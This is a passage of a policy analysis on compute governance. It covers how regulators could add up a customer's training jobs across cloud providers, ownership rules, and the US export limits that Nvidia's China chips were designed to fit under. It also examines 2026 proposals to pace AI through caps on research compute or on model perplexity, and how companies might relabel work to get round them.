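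The next step is to add up the computing used by all of a customer's possible training jobs, across all cloud companies. Jobs that run one after another always count together, since each could have continued from the last one's saved model. Jobs that run at the same time count together only if they exchange more than a certain amount of data. If the total passes the legal threshold, or the combined rate passes the rate threshold, the customer is flagged.

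Suppose the legal threshold is 10^26 operations, as in California, and the rate threshold is 10^18 operations per second, or about 1,000 H100s. Reaching 10^26 at that rate takes 10^8 seconds, a little over three years. A company rents 800 H100s from each of three cloud companies for 120 days and trains one model on all of them.

| Job | Rate (operations per second) | Total after 120 days | Above a threshold? |
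|---|---|---|---|
| 800 chips at cloud company A | 8 × 10^17 | 8.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 800 chips at cloud company B | 8 × 10^17 | 8.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 800 chips at cloud company C | 8 × 10^17 | 8.3 × 10^24 | No |
| All three together | 2.4 × 10^18 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Yes, the rate threshold |

No cloud company on its own would have a reason to flag the customer. But each job passes 10^24 operations, which makes it "potentially training", and the three jobs exchange data, so they count together. Their combined rate is 2.4 times the threshold. The total is only a quarter of 10^26 so far, but at that rate the customer would reach 10^26 in about 16 months.

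Splitting the work over time doesn't help the customer either, because it reduces the total for each job but not the rate. Suppose the company uses 2,400 chips at A for 120 days, then takes the saved model and does the same at B, C and a fourth provider in turn. Each job comes to 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and the four together come to just under 10^26. But each runs at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second, so the first job is already over the rate threshold.

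The rate threshold would produce many false alarms. A company that serves a popular chatbot from 5,000 rented H100s is far above it without training anything. Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed training runs, and argue that inspectors can handle them because only a few companies can afford to train leading models. That is plausible for a training threshold of 10^26 operations. By the same three-year calculation, the rate threshold would be about 100 H100s for the EU's 10^25 and about ten for the draft treaty's 10^24. Inspectors would then have to investigate universities and many ordinary businesses.

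The method only sorts customers into "benign" and "to-be-inspected", so an inspector still has to find out whether a flagged customer's jobs belonged to one model. The cloud records don't show this because they leave out code and data. Chips could in principle certify what they have run without revealing the code or data, but building in this feature would take an estimated two to four years, according to research cited by Seferis and Fist.

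The method would fail if developers could train parts of a model side by side with almost no exchange of data, because the simultaneous jobs would look unrelated and nobody would add them up. Seferis and Fist considered this unlikely to work for leading models. They argued that even a thousandfold cut in communication would leave a visible, regular flow of data, and that a training job should normally send nothing out of the data centre. But they relied on experiments with models of at most a billion parameters, and the largest run in the MIRI study had about 73 billion, so their doubt that the approach would scale is now less well supported. Their argument about outgoing data is stronger for a cloud company, which can compare the traffic with what the chips are doing, than for a hidden site, where only the internet provider sees anything.

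Two of their assumptions are political. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest jobs, and that these companies report to each other or to a common regulator. Cloud companies only partly share such reports today, and an American, a European and a Chinese company would need their governments' agreement to pool records. The reports could protect privacy by using codes instead of customer names, but every company would have to use the same code for the same customer.

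### Who counts as one customer

These totals all start from a list of one customer's jobs. If a company rents the chips in the example through three subsidiaries, the regulator sees three customers with 800 chips each, and nothing is flagged unless somebody has linked the subsidiaries.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes a scheme, borrowed from banking, in which cloud companies would identify the beneficial owners of each large customer. Under the American definition it uses, these are the people who own at least 25% of a company or have substantial control over it. Cloud companies would also watch for customers who buy much more computing than their stated projects need, and would share information with one another to catch evasion.

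Even when ownership is known, a regulator needs a rule for adding up the computing used by firms that share an investor. Suppose one investor owns 60% of Firm X and 30% of Firm Y, and each firm uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP on the same model. If the regulator counts every firm in which the investor holds at least 25%, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, above California's threshold. If it counts only majority-owned firms, the total is 6 × 10^25. If it counts each firm in proportion to the investor's share, the total is 5.4 × 10^25. A 25% test gives the investor a reason to cut the stake in Firm Y to 24%. American chip export controls later took ownership into account too, with similar difficulties.

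"Substantial control" is meant to catch that investor, but it can't be calculated. Someone has to look at who appoints the managers, who pays the bills and who ends up with the finished model. Shell firms, which have no real business of their own, are even harder to assess because the owner on paper may be a stand-in. Cloud companies may do better with the data that Seferis and Fist list as routine, such as payment cards, billing addresses, device identifiers and internet addresses. Two supposedly unrelated firms that pay with the same card are probably one customer.

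The draft treaty's cluster rule avoids most of this by counting chips according to where they are, but a company with 15 H100s at each of 40 unconnected sites would own 600 chips without having a cluster. Drafters could add a rule that anyone who owns more than 16 H100-equivalents in total must register them. Honest companies would find that easy to follow, and it would cover a university whose departments each bought a few chips. But a dishonest buyer would split the purchases among shell firms, and it would again be necessary to work out who owns the chips.

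Ownership is a less useful test when the customer is a state. If companies with the same owner count as one, all of a country's state-owned companies might have to share a single allowance, while private rivals elsewhere would each have their own. China would hardly accept that in a treaty with the United States. Exempting state ownership would be worse, since a government could then divide a project among as many of its companies as it liked.

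A cluster could also be split among several states. Suppose three countries each host ten H100s that train one model together. The draft treats the 30 chips as one cluster because they work together, but Article V makes each government responsible for clusters "within their jurisdiction", and none of the three has more than ten chips. The drafters could fix this by requiring each government to declare any part of a cluster on its territory, however small, but this would work only if governments knew what those chips were being used for.

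### Identity checks at cloud companies

American officials have been trying to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers since 2021, when an executive order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules. In January 2024, the department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign persons who open or keep accounts (Justia, 2024). The proposal relied partly on Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a record in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted.

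California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required data centres to identify any customer who used enough compute to train a model that the bill covered. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 essay, objected that with such a threshold, anyone who wants to avoid the check knows exactly how much compute to rent from each data centre. The objection holds when each company applies the threshold alone, but it is weaker if companies add up a customer's use between them, or check identities at a much lower level than the one that triggers other duties. The essay concedes that checking every customer would be a massive burden.

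The rule now in force is an export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported that a data-centre company in Singapore was suspected of selling this kind of access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and requires a licence to supply the chips to overseas data centres that remotely provide "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other listed countries. Data centres must investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership from those countries.

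According to Radar Digital's *US restricts remote access to AI chips and data centers* (2026), the US rule on remote access also applies when a supplier spreads the capacity over several interconnected data centres, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by dividing one customer's job between its own buildings. But each data centre investigates its own customers. A Chinese company that placed modest orders with several unconnected suppliers would face several separate checks, and each supplier might find its own sales too small to be "significant".

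Other American measures depend on similarly vague wording or on voluntary cooperation. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows some chip exports to China if the recipient uses "rigorous" identity checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in June, that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Because reporting would be voluntary, a customer trying to avoid detection could look for a company that doesn't report.

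These measures are mainly meant to keep certain foreign customers out, but a compute cap requires a running count of what each permitted customer has used everywhere. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closer to that by proposing that cloud companies log each verified user's computing, refuse large amounts to anyone unverified, and open their records to regulators. The proposal would still need a common regulator to combine the logs, and governments would have to let that regulator see what their own laboratories were renting.

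## Chips designed to fit under US export limits

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell their most powerful AI chips to China. The US government identifies these chips by their technical performance. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, has twice made products for China that fit just under the limits. It did this openly, since it publishes its chips' specifications, and both times officials then tightened the controls.

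### Two tests in one limit

Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results, so their value for training depends on both how fast they calculate and how fast they pass data to each other. Under the 2022 limit, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 for computing and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more (Arent Fox, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). The computing score multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip scores 4,800 if it does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

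The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, had already begun imposing licence requirements by letter. It can notify a company directly that a particular product needs a licence, and the requirement applies at once. Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* describes how the October rule turned several such letters into general law. One letter, which Nvidia disclosed in August 2022, covered the company's leading chip, the A100, as well as the forthcoming H100 and any later chip that roughly matched the A100 in both computing and transfer speed.

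Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials would refuse most licence applications for China. But a chip needed a licence only if it reached the thresholds for both computing power and transfer speed, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by lowering either one. It chose transfer speed. The A800, made public in November 2022, had the A100's computing power, but its links were cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, with the H100's links cut from 900 to 400. The limit also covered chips that could be programmed to reach 600, so a software setting that customers could undo would not have been enough.

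The slower links mattered less than officials had hoped, because developers can reorganise training so chips exchange less data. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained V3, the model behind DeepSeek-R1, on 2,048 H800s, using software designed to compensate for the slower links.

### Performance density

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips the rule did not cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it restricted. The bureau dropped the transfer-speed test, as the National Law Review noted. A data-centre chip now needs a licence if its computing score, renamed total processing performance, is at least 4,800, whatever its transfer speed.

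That change was enough to cover the A800 and H800, but officials also expected buyers to get round it with a larger number of smaller chips. They therefore added a second measure:

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Suppose a chip of 800 square millimetres has a performance of 4,800, and so a density of 6. If the designer cuts it into two chips of 400 square millimetres, each has a performance of 2,400, well below the main limit, but its density is still 6 because its area has also halved. The rule requires a licence for any data-centre chip with a density of at least 5.92 and a performance of at least 1,600, so both chips need one.

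To get under the density limit, a designer has to spread the same computing over more silicon. That is expensive because each wafer yields fewer large chips. Padding a chip with cheap silicon doesn't work, since only the area made with modern, non-planar transistors counts in the density calculation.

The density test does not apply to chips with a performance below 1,600. If the designer cuts the original chip into four, each piece has a performance of 1,200 and needs no licence at any density. At the H100's density, a chip just under 1,600 would cover about 82 square millimetres, and ten of them would match an H100 on paper. The buyer would have to connect the ten chips and give each its own memory, which is probably why officials accepted this exemption.

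The 2023 rule also has a lower tier, in which the exporter notifies the Bureau and waits up to 25 days for an answer. The tests for a data-centre chip going to China are as follows.

| Total processing performance | Performance density | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence |
| 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 | Notification |
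| 1,600 up to 4,800 | 3.2 up to 5.92 | Notification |

Below a performance of 4,800, these tests apply only to chips "designed or marketed for use in datacenters", so whether the limits cover a chip depends partly on how the company advertises it. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a performance of about 5,300. The company made the RTX 4090 D for China, with a performance of about 4,700.

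### The H20

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China was the H20. The table compares it with the company's other chips, using Nvidia's published specifications. Each density is the chip's performance divided by its area, which is 826 square millimetres for the A100 and A800 and 814 for the rest.

| Chip | Transfer speed (gigabytes per second) | Total processing performance | Performance density | Licence under the 2022 limits? | Licence under the 2023 limits? |
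|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No, too slow | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | 15,800 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | 15,800 | 19.4 | No, too slow | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No, performance too low | No |
| H200 | 900 | 15,800 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |

The H20's performance is 1.3% below 2,400, the level at which the exporter would have had to notify the Bureau. At that performance, the chip also needed an area of more than 740 square millimetres to keep its density under 3.2. Nvidia therefore used a piece of silicon as big as the H100's to deliver 15% of the H100's performance.

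The 2023 limits dropped the transfer-speed test, so the H20 could have the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second. They didn't cover memory either, and Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100. When a model generates an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for every token, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. This made the H20 good for running trained models, though it was weak for training them.

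On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the published limits hadn't changed and the chip was still below all of them. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia told investors to expect a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and orders that it could no longer use.

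The official reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The 2022 rule already restricted supplies for supercomputers, which it defined as systems whose chips together provide at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a hall with 600 square metres of floor. (A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second.) An owner could in principle fall outside the definition by spacing the racks further apart. The definition also poorly fits AI training, the activity that officials were most worried about, because training mostly uses numbers shorter than 32 bits.

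### After the H20

In the summer of 2025 the government said it would license the H20 after all, and in December President Trump agreed to sales of the far stronger H200. A January 2026 rule then allowed officials to consider licences case by case for chips with performance below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200. The chips travelled to China through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

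A Chinese company with a licence could therefore buy a chip with more than six times the computing power of the one Nvidia had designed to need no licence. But *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that although more buyers had licences, deliveries were negligible and officials in both Washington and Beijing were still scrutinising the trade. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, had pressured staff to speed up approvals.

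In November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

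The export-control rule on renting chips remotely, which took effect that month, has its own limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a "significant" amount of computing means a total processing performance above 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s. The count includes all linked data centres, so spacing out the racks doesn't help, though it might under the supercomputer rule. But a Chinese company that rented 700 H100s at each of two unlinked data centres would be under the limit at both. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether to separate computing for Chinese customers from computing for everyone else.

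The same rule makes it harder to pass off a powerful chip as a less powerful one. Factories that make advanced chips for other companies must presume that a chip is a data-centre chip above the licensing limit, and the November rule removed some of the ways certain foreign designers could overcome that presumption. The factory therefore has to show that such a chip is not over the limit, whereas under the 2023 limits officials had to show that it was.

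### A 49% holding

The limits on the chip itself do not restrict who can buy it. Until the April 2025 letter, exporters could sell H20s to ordinary Chinese companies without a licence, but not to companies on the Entity List. The Bureau puts foreign companies on this list when it considers them a threat to national security or foreign policy, and exporters then need a licence to sell them goods that others can buy without one.

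The Bureau long applied these restrictions only to the listed company and any parts that were not legally separate, such as branch offices, according to DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025). A listed company could set up a wholly owned subsidiary that exporters could supply.

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this gap with *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, which automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by one or more listed companies. If Firm L is listed and owns 51% of Firm M, exporters need a licence to supply M. If L then sells 2% of M to a friendly, unlisted investor, its holding drops to 49% and the rule no longer covers M, even if M keeps the same managers, building and customers. If the investor is also listed, M stays restricted because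 the two holdings still add up to 51%.

Exporters have to do this calculation themselves. They must find out who owns a customer or get a licence, according to Linklaters' *Commerce Department Enhances Entity List Restrictions*. If they can't determine the percentages, the strictest requirements apply (Thompson Coburn, 2025), so a customer gains nothing by keeping its ownership obscure. This default is worth copying, and the EU has a similar one for modified models whose original compute is unknown. It doesn't help when the stake is clearly 49%, and officials would then have to add Firm M to the Entity List by name.

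The rule had been in force for six weeks when the government suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after trade talks with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce between the two countries. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China had also suspended its export restrictions on 16 American companies for another two months. The older standard therefore applies in December 2026, and a listed company that owns 100% of Firm M is no worse off than one that owns 49%.

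The controls on advanced chips use a different test, which the suspension doesn't affect. Since late 2023, sellers have needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, wherever the chips are going. Officials added this test after learning that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. It doesn't use ownership percentages, but if a Chinese company and a Malaysian one each own half of a joint venture, someone has to decide which of them, if either, is the ultimate parent.

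### Did the redesigned chips defeat the limit?

It is hard to deny that the A800 and H800 defeated the purpose of the US export limits. The government wanted to slow the training of advanced AI in China, and its officials concluded that chips outside the limit could do that training nearly as well. The 2023 rule calls the purchase of many small chips a "workaround", which suggests that the government saw it as a way to defeat the limit.

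On the other hand, by setting the limit at 600 gigabytes per second, the US chose to allow chips that transfer data at 400. The 2022 controls were meant to leave ordinary trade alone, and selling chips within the limit is part of that trade. Officials seemed to accept this. When a commenter argued that companies' compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written". Nvidia's position resembles that of the man in an old American tax case who paid a $20 debt with two $10 cheques and owed no stamp duty.

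Nvidia's approach also differed from splitting a bank deposit, because the H20 was a different product with about a seventh of the H100's computing power. A customer who splits $27,000 into three deposits still has $27,000 in the bank, but a buyer needed about seven H20s, each with as much silicon as an H100, to match one H100. The 2023 limit achieved much of what its drafters wanted for training, but it didn't account for the H20's usefulness for running models because it didn't measure memory.

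The A800 and H800 undermined the 2022 limit because it included a measure that Nvidia could reduce without making the chips much less useful to customers. The H20 was mostly consistent with the purpose of the 2023 limit, but officials later decided that they cared about something else as well.

A purpose test would not have helped much. Nvidia's purpose would have been easy to prove, since it openly designed these chips to need no licence, but every lawful chip for the Chinese market is designed that way, including very weak ones. Whether a chip is troublesome depends on what it can do. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo applied that test in December 2023, when she warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off in a way that enabled AI work in China, she would restrict its export the next day. But the H20 could be exported without a licence for another sixteen months.

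A commenter on the 2023 rule asked the Bureau to exempt computers containing a single restricted chip, provided that nobody had put the chip there to evade the licence requirement. The Bureau refused, so a general-purpose computer with one such chip needs a licence regardless of why the chip is there.

### What a treaty could do in the same time

US officials took about a year to restrict the A800 and eighteen months for the H20, and Chinese companies could buy the chips throughout. Once officials had decided, though, the change took days. The 2023 rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the requirements for its leading data-centre chips applied immediately.

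The Bureau acted this quickly by publishing its rules without proposing them first. One commenter asked it to delay the start of future rules so that companies could study them. Officials answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Governments negotiating a change to a treaty would have the same problem, because buyers would learn from months of talks what to stockpile before a new limit took effect.

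Consent is the bigger obstacle to closing gaps under a treaty. China had no vote on the American limits. In 2022 the Bureau committed to replacing its controls if a multilateral group adopted its own, but the main group for such technology, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and includes Russia. In November 2026 the United States was still writing these rules alone. Under a treaty, a government whose companies benefit from a gap would have to agree to close it, and could ask for something in return. The ownership rule shows how such bargaining might begin, because the United States could impose it alone, yet within weeks it had become something to bargain over.

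Some treaties allow faster changes. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limit on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the result binds every member. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each country must ratify. An AI treaty with the same arrangement could lower a chip performance limit from 4,800 to 2,400 fairly quickly, but it would need the slower amendment process to add new measures, as the US did with density in 2023 and memory speed in 2025.

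The emergency power in MIRI's draft agreement would have let the head of the technical body stop H20 sales for thirty days. The ban could have continued after that only if China had voted to deprive its own companies of the chip.

One advantage of a treaty over an export control is that both sides accept the same limit. Each government would worry about how the other's companies might use a gap, which could make both willing to close it. This would work best before either side depended on the gap, so the 25-day notice in the 2023 rule may be the most useful part to borrow. If companies had to notify both governments before selling any new chip just under the limit, officials could object while it was still a design. By April 2025, the H20 already had billions of dollars of stock and orders behind it.

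## Caps on research computing and on model scores: relabelling instead of splitting

Two proposals from November 2026 would limit AI companies in ways they could not get round by dividing a training run or by redesigning a chip, as Nvidia did to get under the export limits. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policy, wants to cap the share of a company's computing that goes into making AI more capable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested common limits on how well a model predicts text. Neither proposal is law. They are meant to delay more capable AI until people are better prepared for it, which supporters call pacing.

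A company could still comply with either limit on paper while defeating its purpose. Under a cap on research computing, it could relabel whole projects as work that doesn't count toward the cap. Under a limit on prediction scores, it could make a model more capable by methods that leave the score unchanged.

### A cap on the share spent on research

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job on its chips in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, with different chips converted to a common unit such as the H100-equivalent. The company would sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The AI Futures Project calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures.

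The relevant category is capabilities research, which includes running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and using AI models to help with any of these.

A company with 300,000 H100s has about 100 million GPU-hours available every two weeks. The table's middle column follows Dean and Larsen's example of a company that isn't pacing, and the last column shows one way that company could meet a 15% cap.

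| Use of the chips | No cap (million GPU-hours) | 15% cap (million GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64 | 14 |
| Serving customers, with the results fed back into training | 2 | 1 |
| Serving customers, with nothing fed back | 19 | 55 |
| Checking for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Other research, such as safety work | 4 | 12 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

Customer work that feeds back into training counts toward the cap, so the company starts at 66% and has to move 51 million GPU-hours to other uses. Splitting a training run doesn't help, because the pieces together use as many GPU-hours as the whole run.

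The blog edition of the plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), estimates that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a feedback loop in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research) by about a year. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable regime in place. They say they aren't very confident in any one detail.

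The cap covers research as well as large training runs because better algorithms are a large part of progress. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that if governments only delayed training runs, companies would keep improving their software and save up the improvements. Rivals could steal these during the delay, and progress could jump when the runs resumed. A cap on the share of computing used for research would also include experiments that only teach the staff something, which the EU leaves out of its training compute total.

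A percentage cap doesn't limit the absolute amount of compute, though. At half of an H100's 16-bit speed, 15 million GPU-hours come to about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The company could stay within its cap and still train a model every two weeks with more than 25 times the compute at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. If it bought four times as many chips, its 15% would be 60 million GPU-hours, nearly what it used before the cap. Drafters could fix the allowance in GPU-hours instead, but that would restrict growing companies the most.

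### Research under another heading

Suppose the company declares 15 million GPU-hours of capabilities research and labels another 10 million as safety research, although much of that work makes its models more capable. It has hidden no chips and logged every hour, but its declared share is 15% while its real share could be as high as 25%.

A company that labels capabilities research as safety research may not be lying, because a method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably makes the model both safer and more useful. *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier post from the AI Futures Project, predicted that regulators would find it very difficult to separate the two kinds of research, because companies know more about their own work than regulators do and most research would probably be a mixture.

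A company could also relabel research computing as customer service. It could train on the answers its models give to customers, or have an outside firm use the company's models to generate training data and sell the data back. In both cases, the chips would be serving a customer. The earlier post therefore suggested that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data.

Dean and Larsen are most worried about two loopholes, misclassified research and computing done outside the company, because a company could use either without explicit deception. Outside computing is another way of splitting work between owners. A cap on one company's share doesn't apply to a friendly research firm that has its own chips and no cap. If the rule covered only leading companies, it would also have to define them, and a spin-off just below the size cutoff would escape.

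### Logs, auditors and the 6% estimate

The proposed logs would make relabelling harder because they record more than the hours used. The entry for a research job lists its owner, code and datasets, the AI agent that started it, and the jobs that followed from it, so an auditor could trace a supposed safety experiment to the training run that used its results. The entry for customer work lists the account, the model, the amount of text and whether any of it fed into training. Some customers have contracts under which the company keeps no transcripts, and their jobs are harder to classify.

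Dean and Larsen would count borderline research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. AI systems and human reviewers would classify the work together. Dean and Larsen concede that a crisp definition is hard to write, but think the exact wording matters little as long as uncounted work can't advance capabilities much.

Because this test is based on effects, an auditor wouldn't have to prove that a manager labelled a project "safety" to evade the cap, whereas American tax agents had to infer a shop owner's purpose from a pattern of deposits. But researchers often don't know what an experiment will be good for until it is over, and the auditors would have to classify thousands of experiments as they happened.

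The earlier post proposed avoiding some of that judgment by replacing the cap with minimum shares, for example 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, with the remaining 5% free for anything. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety work, with limited exceptions, so a company that did capabilities research under that heading would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than deciding what the work was for.

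Publication may also discourage researchers from testing safety methods on the company's best models, if doing so would reveal how those models work. The AI Futures Project would therefore start the safety share at about 5% and raise it only if the rule produced useful safety research. Its forecast assumed that a 25% safety share would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of open capabilities research, so a nominal 5% for capabilities research would really be 10%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of such rules and finds that committing to a fixed share before the safety methods are known has little downside unless safety work also advances capability.

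Dean and Larsen would also have each company describe about 30 of its non-capabilities projects, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 5% of that compute was really capabilities research, the chance of sampling at least one such project is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. If only 1% was, the chance is about 26%. Someone would still have to recognise the project from its description.

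The reports would also need legal force. Dean and Larsen suggest putting them in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, then moving them to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. Companies would state that they weren't misclassifying research or using outside computing to get around the cap. Executives could still lie, and employees could still deceive them.

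Dean and Larsen don't think these basic steps are enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a cap would have strong reasons to beat the audit. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even for such a company, but this estimate doesn't come from a trial. If the 6% is a percentage of the company's whole computing, a declared 15% could actually be 21%, which is 40% more research than the cap allows. If it is a percentage of the declared figure, the real share would be below 16%.

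### A limit on how well a model predicts

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The measure uses the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, written here as p1 to pn:

log-perplexity = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pn) ÷ n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If the model gave the right tokens probabilities of 90%, 50%, 25% and 80%, its log-perplexity is 0.60 and its perplexity is 1.83. Its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between 1.83 equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pre-training loss, because they measure it on a model that has finished pre-training but not post-training.

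In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of text, and that other techniques mostly make use of that intelligence. He published OpenAI's scores as a first step toward a measure that companies could share. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the key paragraph, in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to commit to a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone for that progress is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

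*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Scores are hard to compare between companies, they are detached from tests of what a model can do, they miss progress outside pre-training, and nobody knows how low they can go.

Scores are hard to compare across companies because perplexity is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Two models could predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 910, and still score differently. If one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,400, the first model would score 0.70, while the second would score 0.65 and appear to have passed right through Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would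 look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of words or characters would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment isn't hard.

### Better models with the same score

A company can also make its score worse on purpose. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that at once, but they would have more trouble with a company that changed its training objective or data for reasons that might be genuine, and then reported a worse score. Pachocki's window is only 0.02 wide, so a company that worsened its score by 3% could cross the whole window and still appear to be at its edge. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give the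 model some extra training to bring out any ability the company had obscured.

A company doesn't have to manipulate the score, because post-training can make a model more capable without affecting it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised this when he published his company's scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pre-training loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined scale of ability. The later o3 scored 149, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that its loss was also roughly the same as GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A perplexity limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

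OpenAI's longer record is similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite coming out almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have barely restricted OpenAI for most of that time. OpenAI's scores have since improved sharply, so the same limit would restrict it now.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that uses perplexity and release date to predict a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. At the same perplexity, models improved by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, which improved by 13.3 points a year. The plausible range for that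 percentage is 35% to 75%.

If the result holds for the leading companies, a perplexity cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it holds. Companies under a cap would put more effort into post-training, so the real slowdown could well be smaller.

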